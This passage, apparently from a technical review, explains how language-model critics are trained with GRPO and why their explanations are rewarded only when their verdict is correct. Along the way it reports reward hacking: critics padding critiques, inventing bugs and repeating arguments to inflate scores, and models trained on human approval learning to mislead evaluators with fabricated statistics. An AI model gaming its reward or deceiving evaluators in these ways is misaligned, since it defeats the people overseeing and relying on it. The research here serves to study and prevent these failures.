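# Rewarding a language-model critic's explanations only when its verdict is correct

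## What a language-model critic does and how it is trained

A language-model critic is a language model that judges another model's answer and explains in writing what is wrong with it. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, or the "actor" in some papers. A critique has two parts. The verdict is the overall judgement, such as CORRECT or INCORRECT, and the diagnosis explains where the error is, why it is an error, and how to fix it. The generator can then read the critique and write a new answer, a step called refinement.

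*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example. The question is a story about a quiet king who does every job himself, with a request to summarise the story's setting. The story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The answer gives the setting as a medieval kingdom and then describes the king. The verdict is that the answer contains a flaw, and the diagnosis is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The refinement places the kingdom in the video game Minecraft and keeps the rest almost word for word.

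*CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter layout. Its critic checks answers produced by retrieval-augmented generation, in which the generator looks up documents and bases its answer on them. Every critique must have four fields. The first is a verdict of CORRECT, INCORRECT or UNSURE, and the other three, a location, a reason and a fix, make up the diagnosis. The Minecraft critique would open with INCORRECT, point to the sentence about the medieval kingdom, explain that the narrator names the game, and propose adding the game's name. The refinement prompt warns the generator that the critique may be wrong, and tells it to solve the question afresh and ignore advice that the evidence does not support.

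A generator can also criticise its own work, but checking an answer doesn't give it facts it lacked when it wrote the answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written feedback for language models, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and that a separately trained critic improves reasoning.

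### Help for people who cannot check the answer

Much of the early interest in critics came from worry about human supervision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. This works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Researchers call the problem of supervising models on tasks where people can't easily judge the outputs "scalable oversight". Saunders and colleagues expected that people would find it easier to confirm a flaw someone had pointed out than to find it themselves. Their human labellers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques.

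McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs, then compared human reviews with the critic's. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but caught fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's review to the human one in 63% of cases. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

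The critic also invented bugs, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so human review filters out some of the false claims. But review is presumably least effective on the tasks for which people wanted a critic, because somebody who can't tell whether an answer is right will often struggle to tell whether a fluent objection to it is right.

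### Judging an answer and improving it

A critic needs two abilities, which Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call discriminability and helpfulness in *Critique-RL*, a method for training critics by reinforcement learning. Discriminability is the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, measured by how often the critic's verdict is correct. Helpfulness is the ability to give feedback that the generator can use to produce a better answer, measured by how much the generator's accuracy rises between its first attempt and its refinement.

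A critic could have discriminability alone. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two proposed factors of a large number and see that the product is wrong, but harder to find the right factors. Xi and colleagues show a case in which a critic partway through its training detected the error in an answer but gave poor advice about it, and the refinement was also wrong. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognise flawed answers with how well they describe the flaws. They found no clear trend of the gap between the two abilities closing as models grew.

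In the reverse case, a critic gives decent advice but judges answers badly. Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the critic calls all 100 answers wrong. With its advice, the generator fixes 20 of the 40 wrong answers but makes 15 of the 60 right ones wrong, ending with 65 correct. If the critic had commented only on the wrong answers, the same advice would have raised the total to 80. Xi and colleagues made a similar comparison by supplying an oracle that always correctly identifies whether an answer is right, so the critic only had to give feedback. Accuracy rose for every baseline method. Their own critic, which was trained directly to judge answers, still gave the most useful feedback, and they conclude that judging answers and giving feedback are not entirely independent abilities.

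Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, tested the effect of training a critic on discriminability alone, on helpfulness alone, and on both. The critic reads a web page's source code and predicts which of the page's requirements it fulfils, without access to any browser test. Discriminability is the critic's accuracy on failed requirements plus its accuracy on satisfied ones, minus one, so a critic that flags everything gets zero. Helpfulness is the average test score of the refinements that follow a critique, minus the score of the original draft. The system scored 40.5 on the WebRise benchmark and 33.2% on WebGen-Bench when trained on discriminability alone, and 38.0 and 34.6% when trained on helpfulness alone. Starting with discriminability and then adding helpfulness gave 41.5 and 38.9%. Each single-ability critic did better than the other on one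 benchmark, and the scores measure a whole system in which the generator and critic share weights. The results are therefore only mild evidence that the abilities complement each other, and they don't show which matters more.

Helpfulness is also the harder of the two to assess, because it depends on who reads the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) argues for training a critic for a particular generator, since good advice is of little use to a model that can't follow it. It also points out that a better final answer doesn't establish that the critique caused the improvement. A second attempt may help by itself. When Meng and colleagues trained a version of their system that revised its pages without critique, it scored 40.0 on WebRise, only 1.5 points below the full system, but 26.7% on WebGen-Bench, 12.2 points below.

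*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weaker model to criticise a stronger one and addresses the same doubt by filtering the critiques. It keeps a critique in the training data only if the refined answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness as guidance.

### Reinforcement learning on sampled critiques

The simplest way to train a critic is imitation. Saunders and colleagues collected human-written critiques and trained their models to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning replaces these examples with a rule that can score whatever the critic writes. A language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so repeated sampling will yield different critiques for the same question and answer. Training gives each of several sampled critiques a numerical score, called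 the reward, then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring critiques more probable.

How much better than expected must a critique be to count as good? An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to estimate the reward it should expect, and that model is typically about as large as the first. Shao, Wang and colleagues did away with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Their method samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses the group's own average as the standard. Each output then receives an advantage:

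$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, while $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ outputs in the group. For a critic, the group consists of several critiques of the same answer. Suppose the critic writes four, with rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$.

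| Critique | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

(This takes the standard deviation with division by $G$, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes it out. Some software divides by $G-1$, which shrinks the advantages a little and changes nothing else.)

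Training makes critique A more probable and the other three less probable. This happens to B and C even though their rewards are positive, because a critique's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in the group. If all four critiques had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the group, no matter how many of the four were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about GRPO in general.

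Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. With rewards of 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39, the best critique gets an advantage of 1.41, not far below critique A's, although it leads by only one hundredth of a point. Noise in the scoring rule can therefore cause fairly large updates to the critic based on meaningless differences. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the differences between GRPO and the other two methods to how they handle the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses that variant throughout.

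In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an output receives the same advantage, so training raises or lowers the probability of a critic's verdict and explanation together. If a critique scores well because of its explanation, training also makes its verdict more probable, even if the verdict was wrong.

To keep each update small, GRPO clips the change in a token's probability beyond a set range and penalises the model for drifting from a fixed reference model.

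### Reward hacking, calibration and the gate

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Saunders and colleagues warn that if human evaluators don't check carefully, a generator may learn to give answers that look good and exploit the evaluators' biases. For critics, McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tend to get higher marks for comprehensiveness but are also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. A critic trained only on the comprehensiveness mark could therefore gain reward by writing longer critiques, even if what it added was false.

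Papers on critics often say that a critic should be "calibrated", a word with two senses. In the statistical sense, a critic is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being wrong are wrong, and the same match holds at other probabilities. One could test this on the models of Saunders and colleagues, who measured the probability that a model assigns to "Yes" versus "No" when asked whether an answer has flaws.

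Xiao and colleagues use "calibrated" more loosely. Their critic outputs a label with no probability attached, and by a calibrated judgement they mean roughly one that doesn't raise alarms too readily. A false alarm is a verdict of INCORRECT on a correct answer, and it can lead the generator to make a good answer worse. A critic can be calibrated in this sense but not in the statistical one. For example, a critic that passed every answer would raise no false alarms, but if it also gave 99% confidence each time and a third of the answers were wrong, it would be badly calibrated statistically.

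Xiao and colleagues use "miscalibrated explanations" to mean diagnoses attached to wrong verdicts. To discourage them, they reward the critic's diagnosis only when its verdict matches the reference verdict, the label that training treats as correct. Under this rule, a critic that passed the medieval-kingdom summary as CORRECT would earn nothing for its explanation, however well it argued that the video game didn't matter. The full formula also includes separate rewards for format and verdict, which this rule doesn't affect.

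## Why rewarding explanations by themselves goes wrong

The argument for rewarding an explanation only when the verdict is correct, a rule called a gate, depends on three assumptions. First, an explanation for a wrong verdict must nearly always be wrong too, or the gate will withhold reward from good explanations. Second, the people or models that score explanations must often fail to tell plausible ones from true ones, or they would already give the bad ones low scores. Third, the verdict must be easier to check than the explanation, or the gate will replace one unreliable test with another.

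Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a scorer awards up to 2 points for the diagnosis, and the answer under review is wrong. Critique A has the right verdict, INCORRECT, but explains the error clumsily and gets 0.5 for the diagnosis, for a total of 1.5. Critique B has the wrong verdict, CORRECT, but defends the answer so fluently that the scorer awards 1.8. An ungated reward adds the two parts, so B scores higher than A. If these two critiques formed the group, GRPO would make B, including its wrong verdict, more probable and A less probable. A gated reward would give B nothing because its verdict is wrong.

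The benefit of gating explanation reward on a correct verdict depends on how often wrong verdicts come with sound diagnoses. If 10 of 200 critiques with wrong verdicts contain a sound diagnosis, a scorer that accepts 90% of sound diagnoses and 40% of unsound ones will reward 9 sound diagnoses and 76 unsound ones. A gate would then mostly remove undeserved reward. If 100 of the 200 diagnoses were sound, the same scorer would reward 90 sound ones and 40 unsound ones, and a gate would do more harm than good.

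### What a wrong verdict implies about the diagnosis

To some extent, a wrong verdict makes the diagnosis wrong too. When a critic calls a correct answer incorrect and names the error responsible, the diagnosis must be false, because no such error exists. A critic that explains why an incorrect answer is correct has missed at least one error. But a critique usually contains several remarks, and some of them can be true even when the verdict is wrong.

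Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often critics get only one of the verdict and the explanation right. They studied generative reward models, which are critics that compare two answers to the same prompt, discuss their strengths and weaknesses, and give a verdict on which is better. The answers came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators wrote down the reasons for their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critic's explanation with the human one, and the explanation counted as sound if the two were similar enough.

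Critics that chose the right answer often gave a flawed explanation. This happened in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model trained specifically to judge answers. In one example, two answers list causes of the French Revolution. The critic rightly prefers the first, explaining that both are factually correct and the first is better structured. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

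Wang and colleagues also had models solve problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, and checked the reasoning against reference solutions. They found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare, and they attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers. Faulty reasoning about a maths problem seldom produces the right number, whereas a critic that guesses between two responses is right half the time. A critic that understood 60 of 100 comparisons and guessed the other 40 would get about 80 labels right, a quarter of them by luck.

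Rewarding explanations only when the verdict is correct does not filter out flawed explanations for correct verdicts. The finding that supports this rule is that explanations for wrong verdicts were almost never sound.

However, the measure partly guarantees this result, because it counts an explanation as sound if it resembles the human critique, which presumably argues for the reference label. A critic that preferred the other answer would mostly argue for that one, so its explanation would seldom resemble the human's even if every remark were true. A fairer test would check each remark against the answers. The premise therefore seems safe for questions with a right answer and less so for preferences, where both responses usually have real faults.

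### A gated reward based on human critiques

Wang and colleagues drew the same practical conclusion as Xiao and colleagues and rewarded the explanation only under a right label:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the label is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the label is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the explanation counts, and $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the explanation is similar enough to the human critique and 0 otherwise. GPT-5-mini extracts the core arguments from both texts, ignoring nitpicks, and computes an F1 score. This score combines precision, the share of the critic's arguments that the human also made, with recall, the share of the human's arguments that the critic also made. The F1 threshold is 0.5. Suppose the critic makes four arguments, the human made three, and two coincide.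 Precision is 1/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57, so the critic gets the full explanation reward even if its other two arguments are made up.

Few datasets include human critiques, so for the rest of the data Wang and colleagues trained a second model, the MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the critic's explanation. They kept retraining the MetaRM during the critic's training, and this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. Rewarding explanations only where a human critique existed, and rewarding the critic by labels alone elsewhere, worked worse than using labels alone throughout.

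They also trained a critic without the gate, so its explanations could earn reward even when its verdict was wrong. All three critics in this comparison had 7 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 61.6% |
| Label and explanation, ungated | 62.8% |
| Label and explanation, gated | 63.4% |

(The paper prints 64.8% for the gated critic, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

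Rewarding explanations without a gate was still better than not rewarding them, and the gate added only about 0.6 points. The ungated critic scored higher than the gated one on two of the seven benchmarks. A difference this small could be noise, but the training curves also suggest that the gate helps, since the two critics performed similarly at first and the ungated one later stagnated or declined.

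This experiment may understate how much a gate can help. Human critiques informed the explanation scores, directly or through the MetaRM, so an explanation of the wrong label would rarely have scored well even without a gate. A gate should matter more when the scorer has no human critiques to draw on and can judge an explanation only by how convincing it is.

Even with human references, the critic learned to exploit the explanation score. When Wang and colleagues scored explanations by recall alone, the critic learned to write too many arguments. With F1, it eventually learned to repeat identical arguments, and its explanation reward rose while its reward for correct labels fell. They then told the scoring model to check for repetition.

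### Scorers that accept false explanations

The clearest evidence that training can teach a model to persuade people of falsehoods comes from generators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages. It had to choose between two options and argue for its choice, which is much like giving a verdict with an explanation. The reward came from two models of human approval, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses. In a second experiment, they trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators tended to rely on simple tests of their own.

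People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

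The models barely got better at the tasks themselves. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

Training made the model's false arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The untrained model also made up evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as the reason they agreed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead,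 the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This result is the main reason to expect that tying a critic's reward to a correct verdict would help.

The evaluators worked under time pressure, and the models were small and from 2023. People with more time would presumably catch more errors, though modern models can presumably argue better.

Critics create the opposite problem for human scorers, often persuading them of faults that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that their critics invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than human reviewers. Training reduced the rate, but it remained quite high. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so rewarding critics for catching bugs could easily encourage them to invent more.

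Raters had trouble telling the two apart. They agreed with each other more when they could compare the critiques with a description of a known bug, which was partly why bugs were inserted on purpose. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the raters made the reward worse.

In another of their results, contractors who read a critique reporting a problem in an answer rated "flawless" lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Much of the gap probably reflects real flaws, and part of it arises because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. But some contractors may have believed a false criticism, and the comparison can't show how many.

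To test whether models could do the scoring better, Wang and colleagues used 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. Each model judged the critiques twice, once on its own and once by comparing their core arguments with a human critique.

| Scoring model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

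GPT-4o-mini on its own misjudged nearly three in four critiques, so reversing its judgements would have made it more accurate. The sample is small and hand-picked, and newer ones have replaced all three models tested, so the exact figures matter less than the large improvement from a human reference.

A scorer that starts out accurate can also lose accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained a MetaRM once and did not update it, its accuracy gradually fell as the critic's writing moved away from the examples the MetaRM had learned from.

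Rewarding explanations for how good they look isn't always harmful, though. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* includes a critic of creative writing whose reward came from a judge that was shown the critique but not the revision. Its critiques raised the generator's score on WritingBench by 1.90 points, compared with 0.97 for revising without a critique and 1.49 for using critiques from a much larger untrained critic. Basing the reward on the revision as well increased the gain to 2.78 points. But creative writing has no correct verdict, so a critic can't defend a wrong one, and these results provide little evidence about the failure that a gate addresses.

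Another option is to reward the critic for the results of its explanations instead of judging their text. Xi and colleagues tried this on grade-school maths problems, rewarding some critics when the revised answer was correct and others when it was better than the original. Both kinds became too cautious. They spoiled fewer correct answers but did little to fix wrong ones. A third rule gave 1 point for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one correct. That critic fixed more errors but put more correct answers at risk. Under all three rules, the critics got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other. So a critic rewarded for results still needs a reward for its verdict.

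### Checking a verdict and checking a diagnosis

A verdict is easy to check when there is an answer key. Xi and colleagues mark the original answer against the key and give the critic a point if its verdict agrees. For code, *ExecuCritic* (2026) runs the program and uses the outcome as the target for the critic's verdict. Running the program also partly checks the diagnosis, because a failed run shows the type of failure, such as a timeout or a syntax error, which the critic learns to name. But many different mistakes can cause a timeout, so a critic could name the failure correctly without identifying which line to fix.

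Checking a whole diagnosis takes more preparation. *EnGRICH* (2026), which also draws on the human explanations in HelpSteer3, compares a critique with a fixed list of points. A point counts as MATCH if the critique correctly states all of its essential parts, INCORRECT if the critique contradicts it, and MISSING otherwise. Unlike a similarity score, this separates false claims from omissions. However, a person or model has to prepare the list for every comparison, another model has to interpret the critique, and a true remark that isn't on the list earns no credit.

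A verdict is sometimes harder to check than the explanation for it. Anyone can confirm that a program crashes on an empty list by running it once, but confirming that the program is correct means ruling out failures on every possible input. The premise that verdicts are easier to check applies to those for which someone has already prepared a reliable reference. If the reference is wrong, a gate will withhold reward from sound diagnoses and reward mistaken ones.

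### True remarks under a wrong verdict

The main objection to rewarding explanations only when the verdict is correct is that a critic can notice something true and still misjudge the whole answer. For example, a critic that points out a misleading variable name in a working program but calls the program INCORRECT gets no reward for the remark. The loss is greater if the critic describes a serious bug exactly but gets no reward because it wrongly decides the bug is harmless and calls the program CORRECT.

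McAleese and colleagues faced a related difficulty in deciding what makes one critique better than another. They imagined two critiques of a buggy program, one that describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim, and one that contains only two quibbles. They had contractors rate several qualities separately, including whether the critique identified a known bug and whether it included any invented ones. A gate on the verdict can't make these distinctions, because both critiques pass if both end in INCORRECT.

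The objection is weak for short factual answers. If the critic wrongly rejects the correct year for a treaty's signing, its diagnosis probably contains little of use. Even a true remark can do harm when the critic wrongly rejects a correct answer. Xiao and colleagues found that an untrained critic often caused harmful edits.

The loss matters more for essays, long programs and comparisons of two responses, where the verdict depends on how one weighs many small points. It also matters when people use the comments individually. Contractors working with the critic built by McAleese and colleagues commonly kept some of its comments and deleted others. An accurate comment is useful to these readers even when the verdict is wrong, so scoring each comment separately would make more sense than making the reward depend on the verdict. A compromise is to let the critic report minor flaws under a verdict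 of CORRECT and reward it for doing so. It could then learn to mention the misleading variable name without calling the program incorrect.

A gate also reduces the training signal on hard questions. If a critic reaches the right verdict only 10% of the time, four independent critiques of the same answer will all have the wrong verdict about 66% of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). None of the four then receives a reward for its diagnosis, so the critic learns nothing from them about how to explain the errors it finds hardest to judge. Xiao and colleagues train mainly the verdict first and add the diagnostic reward later, which should reduce this problem because more critiques will pass the gate by then.

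## Preparing the critique format and the reference labels

A gate compares the critic's verdict with a reference verdict. Before training starts, the reference verdicts must be available, and the critique format must let a program extract the critic's verdict. Scoring the diagnosis also requires a reference diagnosis.

### A critique that a program can read

In Xiao and colleagues' system, the generator reasons about a question, sends at most one search query, receives the five best-matching Wikipedia passages, and writes an answer. The critic judges this whole record, called a trajectory. Xiao and colleagues first looked at where trajectories go wrong on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They found errors in retrieval, reasoning and the final answer, so a critique has to name the stage where the error occurred.

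Suppose the question is which country the director of *The Third Man* was born in, and the generator answers "the United States" because it mistook Orson Welles for the director. A good critique would look like this.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | CORRECT, INCORRECT or UNSURE | INCORRECT |
| Location | The stage of the error, with a document number if the error concerns a document | Reasoning |
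| Reason | Why it is an error | Welles acted in the film, but Carol Reed directed it |
| Fix | What the generator should do | Look for Reed's birthplace |

Each field must appear exactly once, in this order and between its own pair of tags, with no text outside the tags. Without these rules, a critic might write that the answer is broadly reasonable but may confuse the director with an actor, and a simple program couldn't tell which verdict that is. A second model could interpret the sentence, but each time it misread the verdict, it would wrongly allow or block the reward for the explanation. With a separate verdict field, the program only has to check whether two words match. It can also score the location, the reason and the fix separately, each against its own reference. A critique that breaks the format gets a penalty and no further scoring.

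The format has room for only one location, so a critic that finds three unrelated errors has to pick one or fit the others into the reason. This hardly matters for short factual answers, but it would for long programs or essays.

### From several teacher critiques to one reference

Datasets such as HotpotQA come with an answer key, but Xiao and colleagues give two reasons why a key isn't enough to label the verdicts. It doesn't show where a trajectory went wrong, and critics' training labels often come from strict string matching, which is unreliable. If the answer in the key is "England", a string match would reject "Reed was born in England".

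Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how unreliable such matching can be in mathematics by rewording correct answers without changing their meaning and giving them to four widely used answer checkers. One accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and another only 53.8%. For one checker in its default setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, so it could mark a correct answer wrong because of a full stop at the end. Another checker wrongly accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more.

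Xiao and colleagues instead have a strong language model, the teacher, label each trajectory in five steps.

1. The teacher receives the question, the trajectory, the retrieved passages and the reference answer, and writes K critiques in the four-field format.
2. A program tries to repair malformed critiques and replaces those it can't repair with a standard entry recording the failure.
3. The most common verdict among the K critiques becomes the reference verdict.
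4. The program sets aside the critiques with other verdicts. It gives each remaining one a quality score, the sum of separate scores for keywords, reason, fix and location.
5. The critique with the highest score becomes the reference, and its location, reason and fix make up the reference diagnosis. If it lacks keywords, the program recovers them from the supporting passages.

If five critiques had three verdicts of INCORRECT, one of CORRECT and one of UNSURE, the reference verdict would be INCORRECT, and the reference diagnosis would come from the highest-scoring of the three critiques with that verdict. Because the outvoted critiques are removed before the diagnosis is chosen, the reference diagnosis always supports the reference verdict. The paper doesn't give K or name the teacher.

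The verdict labels are probably more reliable than the diagnoses. The vote determines only the verdict, so if two of the three critiques attribute the error to the generator's reasoning and the third attributes it to a document, the third can still become the reference by scoring higher. The teacher can also tell from the reference answer that "the United States" is wrong, but not whether the generator misread a passage or never found the right one.

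The correct label is unclear when a trajectory reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a generator might take Welles for the director, wrongly believe that he was English, and so arrive at the right answer. Xiao and colleagues describe the verdict in one place as a judgement of the trajectory, which would make this case INCORRECT, and in another as a judgement of the answer, which would make it CORRECT.

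### The models and the training data

Xiao and colleagues trained on 5,000 of HotpotQA's roughly 90,000 training questions. The critic started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. The generator it criticises has 7 billion parameters and is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already trained with reinforcement learning to use search.

The critic first went through a short supervised warm-up in which it learned to imitate the reference critiques. The warm-up was meant to teach it the format, so that it wouldn't mostly receive format penalties when reinforcement learning began. Two stages of reinforcement learning with GRPO followed. Critiques were limited to 256 tokens, somewhat under 200 English words, and the critic went through the data five times. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, and Xiao and colleagues put the total compute at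 200 to 250 GPU hours.

### Labels from tests, experts and human critiques

For programs, running the code can supply the label, as in *ExecuCritic*, but these labels are only as reliable as the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes one that examined the tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although only about half of these were actually wrong. In another study, an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

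When tests mislabel a program, they tend to mark a faulty one CORRECT, so a critic that finds the bug gets no reward for explaining it. String matching tends to make the opposite mistake and mark good answers INCORRECT. This is worse for a critic, because it then earns a reward for describing an error that doesn't exist.

Mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare and no tests to run. Experts can score them on a fixed scale, and the critic's own score then serves as its verdict. Expert scoring is slow and expensive, so these labels usually cover a small part of the data.

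Comparisons between two answers have a human preference as their verdict label, and the difficulty lies in getting a reference for the diagnosis. *EnGRICH* uses 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, first breaks the human critiques into key points. A smaller model then learns to write such a list from the prompt and the two answers alone, so it can also supply lists for the 48,000 comparisons without a critique. Another model compares the critic's text with the list and labels each point MATCH, INCORRECT or MISSING. If $m$, $e$ and $u$ are the numbers of points with these labels, in that order, the diagnosis score is

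$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With five key points, a critique that gets three right and leaves out two scores $6/8 = 0.75$. If it gets three right and misstates the other two, it scores $6/10 = 0.6$, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. But only statements about the key points count, so the critic can invent an unrelated fault without lowering its score. The F1 score that Wang and colleagues used, by contrast, falls with every argument that the human didn't make.

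The list writer keeps training alongside the critic. It earns reward when its lists rank the critic's texts with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. Where a human critique exists, the lists must also rank texts with equally good verdicts in the same order as the human's key points would.

*EnGRICH* rewards key points only when the critic prefers the right answer. When every critique in a group has the wrong verdict, the critic receives one of them with the key points and their labels, but not the preferred answer, and writes a new critique. If the new critique reaches the right verdict, it replaces the old one in the group.

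The method beat its baselines on all seven benchmarks, but the remedy depends heavily on correct preference labels. If a label is wrong and all the sampled critiques rightly disagree with it, their rewards for the verdict would ordinarily be equal, and the critic would learn nothing from them. With the remedy, the procedure looks for a critique that agrees with the wrong label and rewards it if it finds one.

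### What label errors do to the gate

Suppose a critic's verdicts are right 80% of the time, the labels are wrong 10% of the time, and the only possible verdicts are CORRECT and INCORRECT. The critic's explanation can earn a reward whenever its verdict matches the label, which happens when both are right or both are wrong. How often both are wrong depends on how often their errors fall on the same answers.

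As an illustration, suppose the critic gets 20 of every 100 verdicts wrong and 10% of the reference labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the label is wrong for 2 of the critic's 20 wrong verdicts. If the label is instead wrong for 40% of them, that makes 8, and the label can be wrong for only 2 of the critic's 80 correct verdicts if its overall error rate is to stay at 10%.

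| Per 100 critiques | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right, label right (gate open) | 72 | 78 |
| Verdict wrong, label wrong (gate open) | 2 | 8 |
| Verdict right, label wrong (gate closed) | 8 | 2 |
| Verdict wrong, label right (gate closed) | 18 | 12 |
| Share of open gates with a wrong verdict | 2.7% | 9.3% |

The share of open gates that reward a wrong verdict more than triples, although the labels are as accurate as before. With UNSURE as a third verdict, the shares would be slightly lower, because the critic and the label could be wrong in different ways. The reference diagnosis doesn't help in these cases, because it comes from a teacher critique with the same wrong verdict. A critic that repeats the teacher's mistaken explanation therefore gets the full reward.

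Somebody watching the training would probably prefer the second set of labels, because the critic agrees with it 86% of the time and with the first set only 74% of the time. However, the critic is right 80% of the time in both cases.

A teacher with the critic's blind spots is therefore worse than its error rate suggests. Asking it several times may not help, because the samples come from one model reading the same passages, and a passage that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. If five sampled verdicts were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 94% of the time if their errors were independent, which they probably are not. Using different models may also help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used together as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

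Giving the teacher information that the critic lacks should help more. Xiao and colleagues' teacher sees the reference answer, so a misleading passage is much less likely to fool it about the verdict. This protection fails when the reference answer is wrong or leaves out other acceptable answers. The warm-up also weakens it, because the critic begins by imitating the teacher's critiques, including their mistakes. Xiao and colleagues warn that their labels may inherit the teacher's errors but don't report how often the teacher's verdicts were right.

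### Experiments with wrong labels and faulty checks

Several 2026 papers study the effects of wrong rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, the verifier, scores a model's outputs. The models in these experiments solved problems rather than criticising answers, so the results apply to critics only by analogy.

The most reassuring results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and deliberately reversed some of the test results. In one version they reversed them for a whole group of programs written for the same problem. This is the closest match to a wrong verdict label, because all the critiques in a GRPO group share one label. When rewards change from $r$ to $1-r$ throughout a group, the advantages keep their size and change sign. If this happens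 with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

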